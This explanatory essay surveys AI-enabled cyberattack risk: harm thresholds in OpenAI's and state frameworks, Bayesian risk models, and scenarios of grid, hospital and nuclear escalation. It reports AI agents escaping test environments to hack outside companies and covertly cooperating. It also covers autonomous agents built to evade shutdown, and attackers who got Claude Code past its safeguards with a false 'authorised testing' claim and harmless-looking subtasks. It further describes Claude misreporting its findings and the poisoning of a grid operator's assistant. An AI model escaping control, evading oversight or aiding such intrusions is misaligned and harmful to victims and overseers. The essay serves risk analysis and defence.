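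OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Californian and European rules. It covers cyber offence generally, as the EU does, but uses California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI therefore has two definitions of severe harm, and the financial threshold in one is at least 200 times that in the other.

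### One attack under seven definitions

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to write a worm that locks hospital computers and damages equipment at several waterworks. The gang chooses when to release the worm and collects the ransoms. Sixty people die, and property losses total $3 billion.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
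| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, from one incident | Yes |
| xAI, as Jackson and colleagues report it | More than 100 deaths, or $1 billion, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | On money, if the gang's crime counts as terrorism |
| Meta, 2025 | All four criteria | Doubtful, since NotPetya did more damage without AI |
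| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, with no meaningful human oversight of a cyberattack | No, because people ran it |
| New York, RAISE as first passed | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion, with no meaningful human intervention | No, for the same reason |
| EU code of practice | A large-scale, sophisticated attack | Probably |

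If an AI agent had chosen the targets and launched the worm by itself, the attack would meet both state definitions, though the victims would be no worse off. Many real cases will probably fall in between. A person might pick the victim and approve the ransom demand while an agent does everything else, and California's definition doesn't make clear how much human involvement is "meaningful".

OpenAI's 2025 definition sets such a high bar that some of the worst cases in the literature don't meet it on cost alone. GovAI's hypothetical blackout and Halstead and Righetti's worst-case worms would each cost about $100 billion, though either could qualify if thousands of people died. NotPetya's losses exceeded the lower financial threshold, but many were lost profits rather than property damage, so it is debatable whether all of them would count in California.

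### Why biology usually ranks higher

Authors who compare biological and cyber risks usually rank the biological ones higher, mainly because a disease can kill so many people. OpenAI's framework warns that a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, with few protections available. It also warns of "catastrophe" from hacking but gives no death toll for it.

It is also easier to recover from a cyberattack than from a pandemic. Programmers stopped the Morris worm within days, and Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya. A new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and it can't help people who have already died. Attacks on operational technology are an exception, because a broken turbine may take a long time to replace. Even then, most of the deaths would come indirectly, from failures of hospitals, water supplies and heating.

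Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave both reasons in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expected AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computer systems. But he worried more about biology, because he thought cyberattacks were much less likely to kill as many people and defenders had a better chance of keeping up with them if they invested enough. He also argued that the people able to make a biological weapon have rarely been those who wanted to use one, and that AI could remove this protection by giving an unstable loner the skills of a trained virologist.

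A similar argument applies to worms, since few people who want to cause mass disruption can write an elite exploit. This supports the usual reply that dangerous cyber ability arrives sooner and reaches more people than dangerous biological ability. A hacker needs no laboratory or controlled materials and can test an exploit within seconds, while someone growing a pathogen may fail at a practical step that no chatbot can do for them. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month in 2025, and there is no comparable record of biological attacks.

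OpenAI's ratings give mixed evidence on timing. The company rated a product High for biology in July 2025, seven months before it rated one High for cyber. But it set a lower bar for biology. A model qualifies if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, whereas a High rating for cyber requires a good deal of automation. The first model it rated Critical got that rating because of its hacking ability.

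Biological risk probably should rank above cyber risk for mass death. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, far more than anyone has attributed to hackers. The ranking is less useful for deciding what to do this year, because AI already has the cyber abilities and the losses have begun. It is also a poor reason to leave AI-assisted hacking out of the law, since an attack could kill more than 50 people and still be much less deadly than a pandemic.

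### Abilities without harms

Nearly all of these thresholds are defined by what a model can do. They don't include an estimate of how much harm would result from that capability, which people need to decide whether the safeguards are worthwhile.

The top cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the Critical threshold from its *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, and the middle tier closely follows the High threshold. Yet the *Preparedness Framework* is about harm to thousands of people, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* is about harm to more than 50. If OpenAI had worked out how much harm each ability leads to, the thresholds would presumably differ.

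Jackson and colleagues object that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" let a company decide after the fact whether a model has crossed a threshold. They add that many thresholds don't specify who is using the model, although an expert may achieve much more with it than a novice. They also criticize some companies for comparing each new model with AI systems that are already available, because a series of small increases could then each look acceptable. Finally, they argue that by concentrating on spectacular new abilities, such as breaking into a fully patched network without help, companies may miss a gradual improvement in ordinary attacks that does more damage overall.

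OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed a more measurable test, under which a model would be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing important hacking tasks. An outsider could have checked this, although doubled productivity would be weak evidence of how many deaths or losses a model might cause. The 2025 version dropped the test, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

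Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. They acknowledge that aviation has had decades to develop its practices, and that a framework may not reflect what a company does. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's newness doesn't fully explain the low scores.

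The frameworks are also vague about what happens once a model crosses a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called it very unclear how much assurance would be enough, even at the High level. The framework left the standard for Critical models to be written later. In August 2026, OpenAI's leaders concluded that Astra might be Critical. They had paused some training for two weeks, partly because agents in a company test had broken into another firm's systems, and they kept the largest run on hold until August 28. Then they judged the new safeguards sufficient and released the model. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

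OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than its current framework. Most of that framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

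One big advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can test for an ability before releasing a model. Nobody can observe the harm in advance, and even estimates of past damage are poor, so a rule that depended on a reliable damage forecast might never take effect. But knowing that a model has crossed a threshold isn't enough to predict what happens afterward. By early December, three months after Astra's release, no catastrophe had followed, either because the safeguards worked or because a shortage of exploits had never been the main obstacle. These explanations have very different implications for the next model.

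### The Berkeley proposal

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to set thresholds in terms of risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. The variables can include a model's abilities, attackers' habits, the state of defences and losses. Analysts estimate the probabilities from tests, incident data and expert judgement, then calculate how a change in one variable affects the others.

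The paper's case study is phishing. A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose attackers send 10,000 emails, of which 20% are personalised. People click on 15% of the personalised emails and 5% of the generic ones. The overall chance of a click is then

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.07,

or 700 clicks. Now suppose a new model makes personalising so cheap that 80% of the emails are personalised. The chance rises to

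0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13,

or 1,300 clicks. If one click in a hundred leads to a serious breach, the new model has caused about six more breaches. But if better email filters also halve the number of clicks, the total falls to 650, slightly fewer than before the model existed. A threshold based only on the model's ability to write personalised emails would be the same in both cases.

A real network would have many more variables, and its results would be ranges. Analysts could revise a single probability when new evidence came in and recalculate the rest. A regulator could then see a risk approaching a limit, whereas a yes-or-no threshold shows only whether a model has crossed it.

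The method should work best where data is plentiful, so phishing is a sensible place to start, though it is a long way from catastrophe. There are only a handful of past cases of a worm that disables a large part of the economy, so experts would have to guess many of the most important probabilities. Two careful groups could easily reach answers that differ by a factor of ten, but the network would at least show which guesses they disagreed about.

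Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there are no widely agreed criteria for deciding how much risk is too much. They describe their work as a way to develop thresholds and do not propose a definitive one. GovAI's risk model for AI-built worms, also from 2026, is an attempt to estimate some of the missing numbers for a far more destructive kind of attack.

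## The case for calm in 2025, and the first attacks run mostly by AI

In the autumn of 2025, several experts thought AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophic cyberattack any time soon. Some of them explained why in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. They were judging that year's models, and the full headline ended with "for now at least".

### The sceptics' reasons

John Halstead, a GovAI researcher who later co-wrote its reports on worms and cybercrime, gave two reasons. The first was that past cyberattacks had done fairly little damage. NotPetya, possibly the most expensive attack ever, cost about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01% of the world's output that year, and Halstead said that even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This is an argument from the base rate, meaning how often attacks have happened and how bad they were.

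Halstead's other reason was the skill required. To attack something like a power grid, hackers have to carry out many different tasks and use judgement in systems they have never seen. He called this "a very high capability bar" and thought that AI able to meet it would be close to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, agreed that models were far from able to attack without human direction. GovAI's later study of the power grid reached much the same conclusion.

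Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Transformer that he was "not worried". He thought nobody yet knew whether AI was helping attackers or defenders more. He described the results of people's attempts to have an AI system break into a network as better than nothing but not great.

Schneier expected defenders to gain in the long run. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, but once a defender fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. He suggested that within ten years, the tools that turn source code into working programs might check for flaws automatically, so that developers would fix them before release. This argument is strongest for new software from companies that issue regular updates, and weaker for equipment that may never get the fix, such as a twenty-year-old controller in a waterworks. Schneier also called the period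 before defenders caught up "kind of scary" and expected AI to get better at attacking.

He sounded much less calm in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay published on October 8 (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025). The three wrote that AI agents were already hacking computers and that attackers might be approaching a "singularity event", after which attacks could outpace anyone's ability to handle them. They pointed out that an agent can be useful to an attacker without being better than a human expert if it is faster, works on more targets at once, or covers a wider range of tasks. They also described how defenders might respond, ending with networks that find and patch their own flaws, but called all of this speculation.

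The essay and the interview are consistent, because the essay is mostly about the next few years and Schneier's optimism was mostly about the years after that. But anyone who cites him as a sceptic should probably cite both. By 2026 he expected perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" while software companies caught up with models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

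Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected to relying on the past at all. She said language models and the ways people used them were new, so there was no database from which to calculate the risk, and people might feel safer than they were. She added that society couldn't wait for a disaster before correcting its mistakes, because the first one might be too serious.

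Véliz is right that the record can't set an upper limit on a new kind of risk. But her argument would apply to almost any new technology, and most new technologies have not caused a catastrophe. To go from not knowing how large the risk is to expecting something much worse, we need an explanation of what has changed. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* had offered one in June 2025, based on autonomous weapons built by armed forces. Another is that AI changes who can attack.

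### When the past is a good guide

No cyberattack on record between the Morris worm of 1988 and 2025 cost anywhere near $100 billion. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for events that have never happened: after n years without one, the yearly chance could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. (More exactly, this is the top of a 95% confidence interval.) For 37 years, this gives

3 / 37 ≈ 0.08,

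or 8% a year. So the record alone can't rule out a one-in-twelve chance of a $100 billion attack each year. Even at that rate, such attacks would cost an average of $8 billion a year, less than 2% of the $500 billion that routine cybercrime already costs by the estimate of Lukosiute and colleagues. This is a decent argument for calm about attacks of that size, though a trillion-dollar attack at the same rate would add $80 billion.

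The calculation assumes that each year is much like the one before, but that assumption has already failed twice for cyberattacks. Big worms appeared about twice a year from 1999 to 2004, then nearly stopped once computers became harder to infect. An analyst extrapolating from the record in 2004 would have predicted far too many worms, and one doing so in 2016 would probably have missed WannaCry and NotPetya, which depended on a leaked exploit. Both times, the number of people able to launch such an attack had changed.

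A simple formula shows why this matters. The expected number of catastrophic attacks in a year is the number of groups able to launch one, times the share that try, times the chance that an attempt works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups are able, one in a thousand of them tries in a given year, and one attempt in ten works:

200 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.02,

or one attack every 50 years. A 37-year record with no such attack would be unsurprising. If AI then raises the number of able groups to 20,000 and nothing else changes, the answer becomes two attacks a year, and the old record would have given no warning. But if defenders also use AI and cut the chance of success to one in a thousand, the rate falls back to one every 50 years.

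AI might also raise the share of groups that try, for a reason similar to the one Amodei gave about biological weapons. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier notes that any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives. He thinks murderous doctors are rare partly because their long training also teaches them a moral code. Computers have separated ability from skill by letting "script kiddies" run hacking tools they don't understand, and AI is quickly widening that gap. The new attackers will often be outsiders who never learned a profession's rules.

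An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog replied that the number of unskilled attackers doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. This is partly right, since a thousand people using the same model against the same well-defended bank may all fail in the same way. But some will attack hospitals and small towns instead, many of which are much easier to break into. More unskilled attackers should therefore increase routine crime well before they cause catastrophes.

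Even that could be expensive, and some single crimes already exceed Halstead's typical figure. CSIS notes that North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025.

The risk of the very worst attacks depends on whether AI gives many people abilities that only the best hackers have now. Halstead's two reasons therefore depend on each other. Past damage is a good guide to catastrophic attacks only while those attacks remain too hard for nearly everyone, so the argument rests mostly on the skill barrier. Damage figures would show too late that the barrier had fallen. A better measure is how much of an attack AI can already carry out, and two cases from 2025 gave the first good evidence of that.

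### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

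The criminal set the goals and gave Claude Code a file of instructions containing preferred methods and a false claim that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped to break into networks and collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs to get past antivirus software. It also sorted the stolen files, which included medical records and bank details. It used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned their budgets and the regulations they might have broken. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

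Anthropic concluded that one operator with AI could now have the effect of a criminal team, and that defenders could no longer judge an attacker's skill from how complex an attack was. The case is good evidence for the first conclusion. It is weaker evidence that AI can turn a novice into a hacker, because the instruction file listed specific attack techniques, so whoever wrote it probably knew a fair amount about hacking. Others, however, have described this criminal as having limited skills.

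Other cases provide better evidence about novices. The same report described people with few technical skills who used Claude to develop ransomware, which would once have required years of training. It also described North Korean workers who had gotten remote programming jobs under false identities and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without AI. Teiss' *Claude attacks expose rise of autonomous hacking* describes a later campaign, documented by OALABS researchers, in which a relatively low-skilled attacker used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to automate parts of an intrusion.

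The financial damage was small by the standards of this debate. Even if all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of NotPetya. Such a small loss fits both Halstead's view of the base rate and the view that AI was making a common crime cheaper to commit.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and spent the next ten days investigating. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, some of them against high-value targets.

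The hackers built a program that divided each intrusion into small tasks, each harmless-looking by itself, and passed them to many copies of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences. For the hacking, they relied mostly on free, widely available tools, which Claude operated through the program.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped the targets' networks, found and tested weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems, and sorted the data it took by intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

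People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets and gave approval before Claude moved from studying a target to attacking it, before it used stolen passwords to go further into a network, and before it took the final set of data. Anthropic's shorter summary puts the number of important human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

The hackers had also done a lot of work in advance. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. The figure of 80% to 90% apparently leaves this work out. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. This roughly matches the percentages, since people who do only 10% to 20% of the work can run five to ten times as many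 operations. The work of building the framework also largely had to be done only once, because the hackers could then type in a new target and start again.

Claude's mistakes limited what the hackers could do. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is a smaller obstacle for password theft than for many other tasks, because a program can test whether a password works.

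A handful of successes from 30 attempts is a low rate, which fits Schneier's remark that the results of such experiments weren't great. But a spy agency can accept a low success rate when each attempt takes a few minutes of someone's time.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers disliked the report, mainly because they couldn't check it. Companies that describe an attack usually publish technical traces, such as the web addresses and files the attackers used, so others can look for them on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with companies and research labs.

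Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender made a similar complaint in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, calling the claims bold and speculative. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable Claude's results were. Outsiders would need these facts to check the figure of 80% to 90%. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when the true rate was often several per second.

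The attribution to China was also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, the choice of targets, and the hackers' working hours of nine to six with weekends off. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. They may also have thought Claude was the best tool.

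Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic does have an interest, since it sells AI for defence and has called for regulation, but Meta had one too, because it released open-weight models. It is also not obviously good for Anthropic's business to admit that spies used its product for break-ins.

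Most of these objections are about how much Claude did, and few of the critics seem to have thought the campaign never happened. Separate evidence of the general trend also came in October 2025, when the security firm Volexity published a report, with technical traces, on a group believed to have links to China. Volexity was highly confident that the group was using language models, partly because the group kept making nonsensical decisions.

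Beaumont's point that the techniques were old matters a lot to defenders, who can stop such attacks with measures they already know, but is less relevant to the argument about catastrophe. Halstead had said that major attacks were hard because they needed many skills and a lot of independent work, and Claude did much of that work with ordinary tools. The campaign is fairly good evidence that AI could replace a good deal of skilled labour in an intrusion, but poor evidence that it could do anything the best human hackers couldn't.

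Some critics told the BBC that AI was still too unwieldy for automated attacks. Google researchers had concluded that month that malware using AI was still at the testing stage and not very successful. But in a test at Stanford University soon afterwards, an AI agent called Artemis did better than nine of ten human researchers at finding flaws in one of the engineering department's networks, according to Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills*. Axios still described fully autonomous attacks as out of reach in December 2025, but reported that they now looked unavoidable.

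### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, took a position between the two camps. It found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI, but could not determine whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because a rise in recorded attacks might also come from better detection or something unrelated. The report judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the increase in phishing. It assessed AI's contribution to data theft as limited and probably secondary to other causes, though some of the criminals would have been unlikely to attack without it.

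The evidence on AI's abilities was also uneven. In the final of a 2025 DARPA contest, a much more realistic test than DARPA's 2016 contest, AI systems searched real software for flaws that the organisers had planted. One system found 77% of them, and TechInformed reports that all the teams together found 54 of 63 and patched 43. But an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students solved none of the problems in a professional one. Systems that did well when they could read a program's source code also didn't reliably do well without it, and attackers often don't have it.

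The report's main conclusion was that AI could automate more and more of an attack but could not yet carry one out alone. Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. In research tests, AI systems had trouble with long sequences of steps. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person helped. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that this "doesn't remove the risk", because AI was already letting people with less expertise carry out more attacks.

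The conclusion was reasonable when the report came out, but part of it was out of date within months. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal test environments and hacked outside companies. Bengio, who by then also co-chaired a UN scientific panel on AI, said that in OpenAI's case the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

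The claim about long sequences has also held up poorly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a multi-step intrusion. By early December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the institute's hardest range, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

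## Scenarios of infrastructure failure, nuclear escalation and autonomous attackers, 2025 to March 2026

By the spring of 2026, several groups of specialists had tried to work out, step by step, how a cyberattack could become a catastrophe. Most accepted that past attacks had done limited damage and asked what would have to change. The most detailed attempt was a March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), hypothetical AI systems that could run long attacks on well-defended networks without human direction. The report also covers attacks on infrastructure and the risk of nuclear escalation.

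### Power, water, hospitals and finance

Seven former officials and security experts described the attacks they feared in Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026). Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain. He called an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", though he didn't know whether it would take one year or five. Leon Panetta, who had given a similar warning in 2012, compared an AI-enabled attack to several nuclear bombs and worried that it could disable backup systems too. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, expected attackers to hit one industry or a few targets, because using up their best tools on everything would make no sense. Jen Easterly expected familiar tactics that AI had made harder to spot. None of the seven gave a death toll or a dollar figure.

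Several of them pointed to electricity and water. Electricity probably matters most, because so much else depends on it. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* (2026) warns that if energy fails, several other sectors fail at once. To cause a catastrophe this way, attackers would have to break into the systems of many power companies, black out a large region, and keep the power off until water pumps, hospitals and phone networks ran out of backup supplies.

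Attackers may not need to hit most of the grid to start the blackout. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in the Lloyd's scenario, they had to take down only 10% of the generators they targeted. Keeping the power off for a week is the weakest step. GovAI examined two ways attackers could do this, either by physically damaging critical equipment or by setting off a cascading blackout and then preventing operators from ending it.

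Nobody has managed either on a large scale. Hackers have cut off power in Ukraine twice, and staff restored it within hours. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) attribute the short duration of past attacks to the limits of human labour. A team of hackers can study only so many targets and run so many operations at once, and it needs time after each attack to prepare another. The HACCA report makes a similar point about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian hackers had to tailor each attack to its target, a single software patch could make their work useless, and there were too few of them to keep up a fast pace through a long war.

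AI could supply the missing labour. Bahrami and colleagues therefore propose comparing how fast attackers can do damage with how fast defenders can repair it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers can disable 20 substations a day and crews can restore 30. Each day's damage is gone by the next. If AI lets the attackers disable 50 a day, the backlog grows by

50 − 30 = 20

substations a day, and 140 are out of service after a week. Every one of those outages is still reversible, but the region stays dark for as long as the attackers can keep going.

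The example assumes that the attackers can keep getting back in. Faster hacking achieves very little if defenders disconnect the control systems and run the substations manually, as Ukrainian companies did, but not every utility has enough trained staff to do this.

Recovery time also depends on what the attackers damage. A company can restore many office computers at once from backups, but engineers often have to reprogram industrial controllers one by one, so the HACCA report allows for outages of several weeks. After Russia disabled satellite modems at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, customers needed tens of thousands of replacement modems, sent by post. Broken machinery could take even longer to repair or replace.

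But machinery is hard to damage by hacking. Many plants have mechanical protection, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can override. Hackers who reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant were apparently trying to cause an explosion, but they accidentally shut the plant down twice, which gave them away. Isolating the control systems also helps, although only 16% of organisations in a 2024 survey had fully separated their industrial and safety systems from other networks.

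Ships and aircraft are more exposed, because they can't always stop safely when something fails. In a 2024 accident, a cargo ship lost propulsion and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, which will cost $4 billion to $5 billion to replace. Even if hackers could cause such collisions at will, they would need about twenty to do $100 billion in damage.

The financial system could fail even without a blackout. Lloyd's has modelled an attack on payment systems that would cost the United States about $1.1 trillion over five years. The HACCA report describes a version in which attackers destroy some data and secretly corrupt the rest, so that banks no longer know which records to trust. Such an attack would be difficult to keep hidden, because the attackers would have to prepare inside many institutions for a long time, and if one discovered them, all the others could start searching.

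Hospitals are easier targets. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, told Axios it would be "a very small step" to have a model pick vulnerable hospitals and take them offline. That February, a ransomware attack led the University of Mississippi's hospital system to close all its clinics. When one hospital system closes, patients can often go elsewhere. Mass deaths would probably require many neighbouring hospitals to go offline at once, perhaps through a shared supplier, and to stay offline longer than their staff could manage on paper.

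A cascade could also begin with the AI that infrastructure companies use themselves. Thapa and colleagues give the example of a grid operator with an AI assistant that draws on manuals and incident reports. Someone tampers with one of those sources, which leads the assistant to recommend a plausible but unsafe change. A tired operator accepts it, neighbouring systems come under strain, and other tools reuse the same bad information, which delays the repair. Easterly worried about something similar, and thought attackers wouldn't need new zero-days. The weak point is the operator's approval. A company can make that approval a stronger check by limiting what the assistant may do and keeping a fallback that doesn't depend on the assistant.

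Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said states know the risks of attacking the United States directly, though hackers linked to the Chinese government have already got into some of its infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations lists motives short of war for an attack, such as undermining support for an American administration or distracting it from a military move elsewhere. A brief outage would serve either purpose, with less risk of retaliation than a long one.

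Nakasone also worried that a non-state group could lose control of its AI agents, which might then attack a poorly protected service such as water or food. Deterrence can't prevent such an attack because nobody ordered it. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but a senior energy official said the grid's expansion to power AI was giving adversaries more to attack.

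### An intrusion that looks like preparation for nuclear war

Cyberattacks have rarely led to armed conflict. No state treated NotPetya as grounds for war, and the HACCA report predicts that fear of escalation will keep restraining governments that have time to think. The experts Axios asked tended to consider accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

Nuclear war could start by accident if one nuclear power breaks into another's military network during a crisis, intending only to weaken its conventional forces. Some of the satellites and communication links those forces use also serve the victim's nuclear forces, which specialists call entanglement. The victim might find the intruders, or lose sight of part of its own forces, and be unable to tell whether this is spying, an accident or preparation for a first strike. Its leaders might then launch because they fear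 losing their nuclear weapons if they wait.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) explains how AI could make several of these steps more likely. AI systems that help analysts interpret warnings can give confident answers that are hard to check, so officers may mistake a technical failure for an attack. Faster systems also leave less time to consult anyone, and each side may feel that waiting puts it at a disadvantage. A government that has moved its forces or publicly blamed an enemy may find it hard to back down, even if it then discovers the mistake.

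In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Someone with less time or more trust in the system might have decided otherwise. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, had a related fear that AI would give people enough confidence to press "the Big Red Button".

According to the HACCA report, autonomous agents would add to the danger mainly by making attacks on military systems cheaper, so that states carried out more of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each such operation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accidentally affecting a nuclear system. With 10 operations, the chance that at least one does so is about 1%. With 100, it is

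1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095,

or nearly 10%. The agents would also be less predictable than ordinary malware, and commanders under pressure might use them anyway. States that know little about an enemy's nuclear networks would be more likely to hit one by mistake. So would criminals, whose attack the victim might then blame on a rival government.

Even so, much more would have to happen for an attack that affects a nuclear system to start a nuclear war. The usual argument that leaders would have very little time to respond, because a Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, applies only after sensors report a launch. An intrusion by itself leaves hours or days to investigate, unless it causes a false warning or blinds the sensors when leaders already expect an attack. The weakest step in the argument is therefore the last one, in which leaders decide to use nuclear weapons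 because of ambiguous evidence from a computer network.

Old equipment gives nuclear command systems some protection. American commanders have called the cyber threat to their present systems "fairly minimal" because the systems have few connections and little modern software. But in the 1990s, a firewall flaw could have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. Modernisation will connect the systems to more networks, including ones that conventional forces use.

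Communication between governments is another safeguard, and it has weakened. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their crisis hotline to cover cyber incidents, but after invading Ukraine, Russia indicated that the line was not in use. Better spying could partly make up for this, since a government that can see its rival is not preparing to attack has less reason to panic. But if a government discovered that its rival had been tracking its missile submarines, it might fear it could no longer retaliate and decide to strike first.

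The Federation of American Scientists presents its worst cases as stress tests, "low in probability but high in impact", and does not treat instability as inevitable. The HACCA report calls inadvertent nuclear escalation highly uncertain. Neither gives a probability for it, which seems right because there are no past cases to estimate one from. But the harm would be so large that even a small increase in the probability could matter more than all the other damage described in this section.

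### Autonomous agents as weapons

To count as a HACCA, an AI system must be able to plan and carry out a whole campaign against a well-defended network over weeks or months without human help. It must be at least as capable as a well-known criminal group, the middle level on RAND's scale of attackers. Groups at about this level have caused serious disruption, as in the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company.

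Besides hacking, a HACCA working independently would have to run its own computers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defenders responded. Someone using one as a weapon could do some of these jobs for it, but would run a greater risk of being traced.

According to the HACCA report, the United States and China are likely to be able to build such agents first, probably at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. They might decide not to build them, because the agents could be unreliable, rivals could have their own within months, and simpler tools might do most of the same tasks. In the report's example timeline, which it calls "illustrative, not predictive", other states and perhaps organised criminals get HACCAs one to three years after the first, and technically skilled individuals with a few thousand dollars get them after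 three to seven.

Some of the most serious consequences would fall on organisations that already struggle to follow security advice, such as small utilities and clinics. Criminals have often ignored them because attacking them earned little money. If an agent could attack thousands of them cheaply, their low value to criminals would no longer protect them.

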